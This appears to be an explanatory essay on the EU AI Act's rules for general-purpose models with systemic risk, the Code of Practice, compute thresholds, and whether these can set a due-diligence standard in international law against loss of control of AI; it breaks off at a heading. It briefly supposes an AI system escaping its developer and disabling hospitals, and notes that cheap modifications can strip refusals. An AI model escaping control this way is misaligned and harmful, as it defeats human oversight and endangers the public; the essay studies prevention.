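# The EU's systemic-risk rules and General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a standard for preventing loss of control of AI

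## What the EU rules require and how they came about

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Most of it concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as software that sorts job applications or assists in surgery. Articles 51 to 56 concern the models that such systems are built on, and some of these articles apply only to the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office.

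A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it. A company may use its model in a chatbot and a programming assistant, while other companies pay for access and build their own products on it. Article 3(63) calls a model general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different products. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, cites recital 99, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. The recital gives large generative models as the typical example because they can flexibly produce text, sound, images or video. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market.

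According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers whose models carry systemic risk have further duties, and these are the ones that bear on loss of control.

### Systemic risk and the four duties of Article 55

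In the Act, "risk" combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a risk to count as systemic:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The cause may be the models' wide reach, or harm that has already occurred or is "reasonably foreseeable", whether to society at large, to people's fundamental rights, or to their health, safety and security.
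- It can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", that is, it can pass from the model into the many products that depend on it.

The wording suits loss of control well for a market regulation. "Reasonably foreseeable" includes harms that have not yet happened, so the duties apply before a first disaster. The definition also compares models with the most advanced ones, so it keeps up with the technology better than a list of specific capabilities would. In practice, the amount of computation used in training largely determines which models are covered. The phrase "loss of control" comes from the Code, not Article 3(65), and the Code's signatories must always treat it as a systemic risk.

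The reference to the Union market limits the definition of systemic risk. As worded, the definition excludes harm that falls only on people outside the EU. The EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market, although recital 1 also mentions health, safety and fundamental rights. The limit may matter little for an AI system that has escaped human control, because the damage would be unlikely to stop at the EU's border. But under international law a state owes its duty of prevention to other states, and Parliament and the Council did not write the Act with that duty in mind.

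Article 55(1) gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- **Evaluate the model.** Developers must do this "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The duty includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and developers must document the tests.
- **Assess and mitigate systemic risks.** The duty covers "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
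- **Report serious incidents.** Developers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and about possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- **Protect the model and its infrastructure.** Developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

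These provisions are short, and what they require depends heavily on how words such as "adequate" and "undue" are interpreted. Article 55(1) does not specify when a model is too dangerous to release, though one could argue that a duty to mitigate implies such a limit. The Act does set a limit of this kind for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 9(5), their developers must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". For the most capable models, only the Code contains an equivalent step.

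### How the Code came about

A code of practice under Article 56 is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show how they meet duties the law states only in outline. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate the drafting. It may invite developers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry and academia may support the work. The code should cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, identify the type and nature of the systemic risks, and set out measures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability.

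Parliament and the Council intended codes as a stopgap. Under Article 55(2), developers can rely on a code until a harmonised standard is available, a technical standard that the European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. If no code was ready within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could issue common rules itself.

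Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 bind every developer of a model with systemic risk. A developer that does not rely on the Code or a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it meets those duties by other adequate means.

Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts chaired the working groups that prepared the text and included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has warned for several years about the risks of advanced AI. Drafting took about nine months and ran past the original end date of May 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That date matches the deadline in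 Article 56(9), nine months after the Act entered into force. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

Model developers were among the stakeholders who gave input on the Code. This supports using the Code as a measure of reasonable care, because it makes it harder for a developer, or a government speaking on a developer's behalf, to claim that the measures are impracticable. But it also gives some reason to suspect that the measures are less demanding than those outside experts would have written on their own.

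The Code has three chapters, each with its own authors. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security Chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the page, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not listed.

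### The ten safety commitments

The Safety and Security Chapter consists of ten commitments. In brief, and following artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories undertake to:

1. **Framework:** write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how the company manages systemic risk, follow it and keep it up to date.
2. **Identification:** identify systemic risks through a structured process, and write scenarios of how each could come about.
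3. **Analysis:** study each risk through model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of likelihood and severity, and monitoring after release.
4. **Acceptance:** set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and go ahead only if the risks meet them.
5. **Safety mitigations:** build in safeguards throughout the model's life, such as data filtering, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages.
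6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model against theft and unauthorised access.
7. **Model Report:** give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, and update it as the risks change.
8. **Responsibility:** assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, provide the resources, and protect whistleblowers.
9. **Serious incidents:** track serious incidents and report them within fixed deadlines.
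10. **Records:** keep records of the safety work for at least ten years, and publish summaries where this is needed to reduce risk.

A signatory notifies the Commission once a model it is training meets the threshold for systemic risk. It must confirm its Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The signatory also runs light evaluations, which may be automated, at points it has chosen and justified beforehand, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computation.

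The signatory must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identifying the risks. After launch it monitors the model and reviews the Framework at least once a year. It must repeat the full assessment if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, or if the use of the model changes substantially.

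The commitments on evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and security correspond closely to Article 55(1). Others have no explicit counterpart there, notably those on acceptable risk, the allocation of responsibility inside the company and whistleblower protection. A country that copied only the wording of Article 55 would therefore adopt much less than one that also copied the Code, so anyone proposing "the EU rules" as a standard should specify whether they include the Code.

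### Dates and the 2026 amendments

The Act took more than three years to pass. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The legislators added one during the negotiations. The EU affairs documentation site europeansources.info lists the main steps up to publication.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach an informal agreement on the text |
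| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act; publication follows on 12 July |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55, begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the duties for models released since 2 August 2025 |
| 2 August 2027 | The AI Office can enforce them for older models too |

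The duties applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. As of October 2026, the Office has had enforcement powers for about two months, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will interpret words like "adequate".

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and has been in force since July 2026, postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It does not change the definitions of a general-purpose model and of systemic risk, or Articles 51 to 55. Its recitals explain the new dates for other parts of the Act but mention no postponement for general-purpose models. News reports of a delay to the EU's AI rules may therefore give the wrong impression about the rules for these models.

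The amendments change the status of codes of practice. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could give a code "general validity within the Union" by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts a law into effect. Parliament and Council have removed that power because, according to recital 41, codes have "limited legal effect" and following one creates no presumption that a company complies with the law. The AI Office and the AI Board previously shared the task of deciding whether a code is adequate. The Commission now decides this alone, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

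The Commission can therefore no longer turn the Code into general rules by approving it. Under Article 56(9), it could still issue common rules if the AI Office found the Code inadequate. A new paragraph in Article 64 provides that the AI Office must have adequate resources for enforcement, but it is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" and guarantees no particular sum. The European Parliament and Council also extended the AI Office's remit over AI systems in which the model and the product come from the same corporate group.

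### The question for a state

If an AI system developed in one country escapes its developer's control and disables hospitals in another, the government of the first country will probably answer any complaint by saying that it did not build the system, that nobody can prevent every accident, and that it took reasonable care. All of that may be true, but a court, an arbitrator or a foreign ministry then has to decide what reasonable care would have been, which means naming the measures a careful government would have had in place. The EU has written a fairly detailed set of such measures, and several of the leading developers have agreed to follow them. Can other states be judged against these measures, and where are the measures too weak?

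## What a state owes: six questions drawn from the duty of prevention

States owe one another a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, and courts have clarified this duty in disputes over smelter fumes, pulp mills and greenhouse gases. The duty is part of customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law, so it binds even a state that has signed no agreement on AI. Because custom has no official text, anyone who wants to know what the duty requires has to look at judgments and the work of legal experts.

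### The sources of the duty

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, traced the history of the duty in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal ruled in the *Trail Smelter* dispute between the United States and Canada that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. In *Corfu Channel* in 1949, the Court held more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. By 2010 the Court had a general formula for environmental harm, under which a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

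The 2010 case concerned two pulp mills on the River Uruguay, which Argentina and Uruguay share under a 1975 treaty. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and supervise both public bodies and private companies, for instance by monitoring what they do.

According to the International Court of Justice's press release on its judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Uruguay had breached its obligations to co-operate with Argentina and with the two countries' joint river commission, but not its obligations to protect the river environment. It had sent Argentina the environmental assessments only after authorising the mills, weeks late in one case and months late in the other. A government can therefore breach its obligations even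 if nobody proves any damage, though in this case the procedural obligations came from the 1975 treaty.

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law, tried to set out the duty in a series of articles with a commentary. The articles apply to lawful activities that carry "a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". These include activities where harm is very unlikely but would be grave, which describes loss of control of AI fairly well. The Commission decided not to list dangerous activities because fast-moving technology would soon make a list out of date, so the absence of AI from the articles is no argument against applying them to it.

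The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. They matter mainly because courts and scholars use them, as the International Court of Justice did when it quoted the commentary in 2025.

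In that opinion the International Court of Justice answered a request from the General Assembly, which wanted to know what states owe one another over greenhouse gas emissions. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they set out the Court's considered view of the law. Some participants argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. The Court disagreed and applied it to global environmental concerns. It then set out the elements of due diligence:

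- appropriate measures, meaning a national system of laws, procedures and enforcement that covers public and private operators
- scientific and technological information, which a state must actively seek out
- relevant international rules and standards, including non-binding ones
- the capabilities of the state
- precaution, so that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay
- risk assessment, including environmental impact assessment
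- notification of other states and consultation with them, where the risk calls for it.

The Court added that whether and how an element applies is an objective matter, so a government's opinion that it has done enough does not settle the issue.

### Effort, outcome and the gravity of the harm

The duty of prevention is an obligation of conduct, not of result, a distinction the Court took from its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, but it need not succeed. If a developer loses control of a model despite good rules, competent inspectors and prompt warnings, its home state may still have met the duty. A state that leaves its developers unsupervised cannot cite the absence of harm so far as evidence that it took care.

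The Court considers the probability and severity of harm together, and the standard of conduct it expects of a state becomes more demanding as they rise. A factory with a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills a hundred people has the same expected toll, ten deaths, as a laboratory with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills ten thousand. A regulator who looked only at probability would neglect the laboratory.

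A further reason for care is that compensation often cannot restore the earlier situation, which is why the International Law Commission preferred prevention. This reason becomes stronger as the harm gets worse. After a permanent loss of control, a state might never be able to repair the harm it had failed to prevent.

For climate change, the Court called the required standard "stringent" because scientists had "indisputably established" the risk in the reports of the UN's climate panel. Scientists have reached no comparable agreement on how likely people are to lose control of AI. The case for an equally stringent standard therefore rests largely on the severity of the harm, and a government that doubts the danger could contest that case.

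### Whether the duty covers AI

*Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a chapter written in 2021 for a handbook on AI and warfare, applies the duty directly to AI. Coco and Dias start from the view that international obligations apply to new technologies unless their wording limits them to old ones. Two general obligations matter most. Under the rule from *Corfu Channel*, a state is responsible only if it knew, or should have known, of an act on its territory that was contrary to another state's rights. Under the no-harm principle, a common name for the duty that the International Law Commission set out, a risk of significant harm is enough, even if the activity is lawful. The no-harm principle better fits the case of an AI system that escapes its developer, since the developer may have broken no law and its government may have known only of a general risk.

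Most of Coco and Dias's examples concern autonomous weapons, facial recognition and disinformation. They recommend that states assess a system throughout its life and check, among other things, whether humans keep real control over it and whether its use has sufficient limits in unforeseen circumstances. Where nobody can explain a system's decisions, they suggest that states avoid machine learning and perhaps return to older rule-based programs, which would rule out today's large models. Their list is a proposal, not a description of what states already accept as law.

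They also hold that a state breaches the no-harm principle only once harm has happened and the state has failed to compensate the victim. If so, nobody could bring a claim for poor prevention before the harm occurs. However, the International Court of Justice accepts that a state may have to answer separately for breaching procedural obligations such as notification. The timing makes little practical difference to judging a state's measures today, because measures that would count as due diligence after an accident have to be in place before it.

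It is uncertain whether the customary rule covers harm by software. The International Law Commission confined its articles to harm through "physical consequences". Coco and Dias regard this as a practical choice by the drafters and believe that the custom is wider. They point out that the no-harm principle grew partly out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and that UN surveys of state practice mention lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. This evidence is rather thin, because none of the harms in the surveys involves software and the lost-revenue example comes from one judge's separate opinion. Finland, France and the Netherlands have invoked due diligence for the use of information technology, which is more relevant. But all three are EU members, so their statements are weak evidence of what the rest of the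 world accepts.

This doubt matters less for loss of control, because an AI system that spreads as data can cause harm that is physical by any definition, such as injuring patients by cutting off a hospital's power supply. A strict reader could still object that the International Law Commission had in mind a physical cause as well as a physical result. If only the result must be physical, the duty covers damage to hospitals, power grids and water supplies, but it may not cover wiped bank records or manipulated elections.

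A government could also argue that nobody can foresee a catastrophe that has never happened. In the pulp mills case, Uruguay accepted that it had to assess the mill's effects on other states but denied any need to consider "remote or purely speculative risks". But the bar for foreseeability is fairly low. In 2025 the International Court of Justice held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a state must not wait for scientific certainty before acting.

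In their discussion of human rights, Coco and Dias go further and argue that governments cannot use AI's unpredictability as an excuse for inaction, because they already know about it. This argument is too broad as a test of foreseeability. If knowing that AI is unpredictable were enough, every harm that AI might do would be foreseeable, and the requirement would be meaningless.

The EU's Code provides narrower and better evidence, because companies that signed it, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have undertaken to assess loss of control. If a country's leading developers have made that commitment, its government can hardly call the risk purely speculative. It can still dispute how likely the harm is, which affects how much care it owes.

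### The six questions

The Court's elements are too general for checking a particular law on AI. The following six questions apply them to loss of control:

1. Reach: do the rules cover every actor under the state's jurisdiction who could create the risk?
2. Foresight: must these actors look for loss of control with the best available science?
3. Limit: is there a level of risk at which work must stop, and who sets it?
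4. Safeguards: do the rules require effective measures against the risk?
5. Warning: do developers report incidents in time, and do other states learn of them?
6. Vigilance: does a capable authority enforce the rules?

The question of reach comes from *Pulp Mills*, in which the International Court of Justice held that due diligence extends to "all activities which take place under the jurisdiction and control" of the state, whether the operator is public or private. According to the International Law Commission, territory is the main criterion for jurisdiction, and where several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each of them must comply. A model's developer may be in one country and its servers in another, so more than one state may owe the duty. A law that exempts some developers for reasons unrelated to risk would fall short on reach.

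The same judgment supports the question about foresight. A state planning works that could affect a shared river cannot claim due diligence unless it has assessed their potential effects. It must do so before the project starts and continue monitoring once the project is running. In its 2025 opinion, the Court treated this as one application of a more general rule on assessing environmental risks, and required states to seek the scientific information they need. The Court did not specify in either the judgment or the opinion what an assessment must contain, so there is room to argue over whether a particular set of tests for loss of control is enough.

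Of the six questions, the one about the limit has the weakest basis in existing law. The International Law Commission's articles leave dangerous activities lawful and give the affected states no veto over them, and none of the sources sets a general level of risk at which work must stop. The question rests on the inference that a state cannot reliably prevent significant harm unless someone can halt the activity that would cause it, and that whoever has that power needs a criterion for using it.

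The pulp mills case had such a criterion. The joint river commission had set standards for water quality, and since nobody had established that the mill's discharges exceeded them, the Court could not find that Uruguay had violated its obligations. The commission represented both countries. With AI, the developer may set the limit for its own model, although it has a commercial interest in a lenient one. A government could reasonably reply that the duty of prevention does not explicitly require a fixed limit. It would then have to explain how it decides when a project has become too dangerous.

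The Court expects states to use readily available technology as a safeguard where it can deal with a risk, although cost affects what is reasonable. It also considers the purpose of the rules, and on climate change it asked for mechanisms designed to achieve the emission cuts that prevention requires. By the same reasoning, requiring a developer to write a safety plan would not be enough if the rules didn't set out what the plan has to achieve.

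The question about warning draws on the obligation to notify and consult other states. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court held that Uruguay had to notify Argentina before deciding on the mills, while Argentina could still influence the decision. It also held that information from the companies could not replace information from the government, so a developer's blog post about an incident would presumably not fulfil a state's duty to warn. Extending the duty from planned factories to AI incidents is again an inference, but a modest one. If a state must tell its neighbours about a planned project that could harm them, it would be strange if it could keep silent about a danger that has already materialised.

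The vigilance requirement comes almost word for word from *Pulp Mills*. In 2025 the Court adopted a fuller description from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Under that description, a state needs laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must monitor the system closely enough to make it work. For AI, this means the state needs an authority whose staff can understand a developer's evidence and have the power to act on it.

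On all six questions, the standard should be higher for a state with a strong economy and well-developed institutions than for one with few resources, though limited means do not excuse undue delay.

### Whether EU law can serve to judge another state

The Court's reference to international standards invites an argument that uses the EU rules against countries outside the EU. It might run as follows:

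1. Every state must use all reasonable means to prevent significant cross-border harm.
2. Loss of control of an advanced AI model is a foreseeable cause of such harm.
3. EU law requires a certain measure against it, such as a risk assessment before release.
4. Another state hosts comparable developers but requires neither this measure nor an equivalent.
5. That state has therefore failed to exercise due diligence.

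The duty of prevention is settled law, at least for environmental harm, and it plausibly applies to AI, though that is open to dispute. The laws of the EU and the other state show what each requires. But the argument does not yet explain why EU law should matter to a country outside the EU, so its conclusion does not follow. A claimant could try to fill this gap by arguing that the EU measure has become customary international law, that it is a relevant international standard, or that it proves what is feasible.

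Custom would be the most powerful of these, since it would bind the other state directly. But it requires a general practice that states follow because they consider it law, and one bloc's legislation only contributes to such a practice. The objection that the Act is a regional market law is also strong here, because such a law is poor evidence that the EU believed international law required it to act.

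The International Court of Justice held that a state outside the climate treaties has "the full burden of demonstrating" that it meets its customary obligations if it does not co-operate in a way equivalent to the members. This is only a weak analogy for a claimant who argues that a state without anything like the AI Act must also show that it meets its obligations. Nearly every state has joined the climate treaties, and the Court relied on the general practice of states in carrying them out. No treaty with such wide membership supports the AI Act.

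Regulation that begins in a few countries can still become customary international law. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice found that environmental impact assessment had "gained so much acceptance among States" that general international law may now require it, but the Court let each state decide what the assessment must contain. If AI regulation develops in the same way, a bare duty to assess advanced models for loss of control could become customary long before the Code's detailed procedures do.

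It is easier to argue that the EU rules are a relevant international standard, because such a standard need not be binding. The Court includes recommended technical norms and practices among the standards that states should consider. The Code somewhat resembles these, since independent experts drafted it. But they drafted it under an EU procedure, and governments outside the EU had no vote on it.

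The objection that other states never consented is therefore serious. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina relied on the Espoo Convention, a treaty on cross-border environmental assessment from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, but the Court set it aside because neither country had joined it. The Court did hold that the two countries had to take account of non-binding guidelines from the UN Environment Programme, but it did so because their own 1975 treaty required them to consider such guidelines. The Code also has limited legal effect within the EU, and it would be odd to give it more weight against a foreign government than it has in favour of a developer that follows it.

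Feasibility is the most secure link between the EU rules and the duty of prevention, and it does not depend on consent. The duty covers the means reasonably available to a state, and if companies carry out a measure under the EU rules, that is evidence that the measure is available. A court that accepts this evidence still applies the customary duty, not the AI Act. It treats the EU's experience as a fact, much as it would treat an engineer's testimony about what a filter can remove from waste water. The evidence is relevant even though the EU was regulating its own market, because a rule's purpose does not affect whether companies can comply with it.

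The evidence is strongest where the same company works under both legal systems. If OpenAI can assess a model for loss of control before it enters the EU market, the US government cannot easily argue that the same assessment is impractical in California. The evidence is weaker for China, because the European Commission does not list DeepSeek among the Code's signatories. It is also weaker for measures that companies have mainly promised rather than carried out. Enforcement has only just begun, and a signature shows that a company believes it can take a measure but does not prove that it has.

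A government could reply that if EU law shows what reasonable states do, so do the lighter laws of other countries. This is a good objection to treating EU law as custom or as an international standard. It is less convincing on feasibility, because companies that obey a strict rule show that the measure is possible, even if other countries have laxer rules.

Cost is the harder issue. The International Court of Justice accepts that cost may be crucial to what one can reasonably expect of a state. Because the EU hosts few of the leading developers, it may be more willing to impose costs on them than countries that depend on them for jobs and tax revenue. Those countries could argue that the EU's standard is too costly to expect of them. Developers that signed the Code voluntarily have weakened this argument, but only for the measures they agreed to.

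States presumably have some choice of safeguards against loss of control, just as they may decide the content of their impact assessments, so proof that a measure is feasible does not make the EU's version of it obligatory. A state that lacks a particular EU measure can defend itself by showing that it has something equally effective. It cannot simply point to its own legislation. Uruguay argued that its domestic rules allowed it to authorise the mills before sending Argentina the assessments, and the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had put its own law above its international obligations.

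## Question one: which models and developers are covered

The four duties of Article 55 depend on the model, not on the size or home country of the company that made it. A developer in California or Beijing has these duties if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and it must appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. The duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk. The Act exempts developers of other open-source models from some paperwork, but that exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk.

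Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

### The compute threshold

Only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation with decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

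Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the earlier figure of 10²³.

A model legally carries systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and training compute is only evidence of this. A model below the compute threshold can therefore qualify, and its developer has the duties as soon as it does. But unless the Commission adds other criteria, developers must notify it only on the basis of compute, so a developer could have the duties without the AI Office knowing that the model exists.

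For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The factor of 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

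Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

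Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they use. The European Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that developers use half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days. Either method may be off by up to 30% of the reported estimate, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have exceeded 10²⁵.

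### What the threshold misses

The formula covers training on a fixed body of text, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. But under recital 111, the legal count includes all activities before deployment that are meant to improve the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, the European Commission expects the developer to count the compute for all 100, unless the data are public. The 70-billion-parameter model above would therefore cross the threshold if reinforcement learning and similar work added another 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

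Some compute does not count even under the wider definition:

- the training of a larger model whose outputs then serve to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- experiments that only taught the developer's staff how to train more efficiently
- compute spent when people use the finished model, although a model with more time to work on a problem can often solve harder ones.

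Distillation is probably the most serious of these gaps. If a company distils the 400-billion-parameter model into one with 70 billion parameters, the smaller model may keep much of the larger one's ability, but the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger one is not counted towards the smaller one's total. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and specialised smaller models advance.

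The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities and defends it mainly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. Compute also has an advantage for preventing loss of control, because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. A compute threshold therefore makes sense as a first filter, provided that the authority has some way to catch the models the threshold misses.

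### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Developers reserve compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their compute use before the main training run starts. The notice must give the figure and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life.

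With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast test results. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees with the developer, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

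The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which is a drawback for preventing loss of control. The European Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level and expects the bar to rise as models improve. A developer could therefore escape the duties by showing that its new model is well behind the leaders, even if the same model would have been among the most capable two years earlier. A competitor's better model does not make this one any less able to evade its operators. It may do less damage once defenders have stronger models of their own, but the definition does not require anyone to check whether they do.

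### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. The Commission notes in its answers to common questions about AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. These two criteria are the most relevant to loss of control, because a model that can run programs unsupervised has more ways to escape than one that only answers questions.

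Designation could cover distilled models that fall below the threshold, but it takes effect more slowly than the threshold does. The Commission first has to find out about a model that nobody had to report, and the duties begin only when it informs the developer of its decision. From six months after that decision, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold whose developer failed to notify it, and may fine the developer for that failure.

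Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It could lower the threshold to cover small, efficient models, or raise it to exclude older models that are no longer state of the art.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies adapt other developers' models, and the Act does not specify when such a company becomes the developer of a new model. The European Commission has proposed, as a rule of thumb, that it does so when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the 10²⁵ threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company that modified it takes on the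 duties of Article 55.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the one-third compute threshold. The threshold is also a poor measure of loss-of-control risk, because a company may need only a small fraction of the original compute to remove a model's trained refusals or teach it to work longer without supervision. However, the threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore hold a company responsible for a modification that uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous.

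Otherwise the original developer stays responsible. The Commission justifies the rule on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above a third, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This is hard when anyone can download the model, since the developer may never learn what others have done with it. The platforms that host such models might know more, but according to CERRE the Act barely covers them.

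### Models outside the rules

A model can be far above the threshold and still fall outside the rules, at least for a time:

- The developer does not place it on the EU market. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company takes over the duties.
- The work is still at the research stage. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".
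- The use is military. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them.
- The model is older. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line.

The first exit shows how much a market law differs from the duty of prevention. A state owes that duty mainly for what happens on its territory. If a company trained a powerful model in Paris and offered it only to customers in Asia, France would still owe other states reasonable care, but the Act's market trigger would not apply. Conversely, the Act covers a Californian developer with customers in Paris, although the United States has the most obvious duty to supervise it.

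The military exemption applies only when the use is exclusively military or for national security, so a model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies remains covered. The EU could hardly have gone much further, because national security is largely a matter for the member states. But due diligence also covers public operators, so a government whose army trains its own models needs separate rules for them.

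Older models have until August 2027, less than a year from now, to comply, and this later deadline may also cover some newer releases. The European Commission applies it to older models throughout their lifecycle, and treats everything a developer builds from the same main training run as one model. An update released in 2026 but built on a 2024 training run therefore appears to have until August 2027 as well.

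### Internal use

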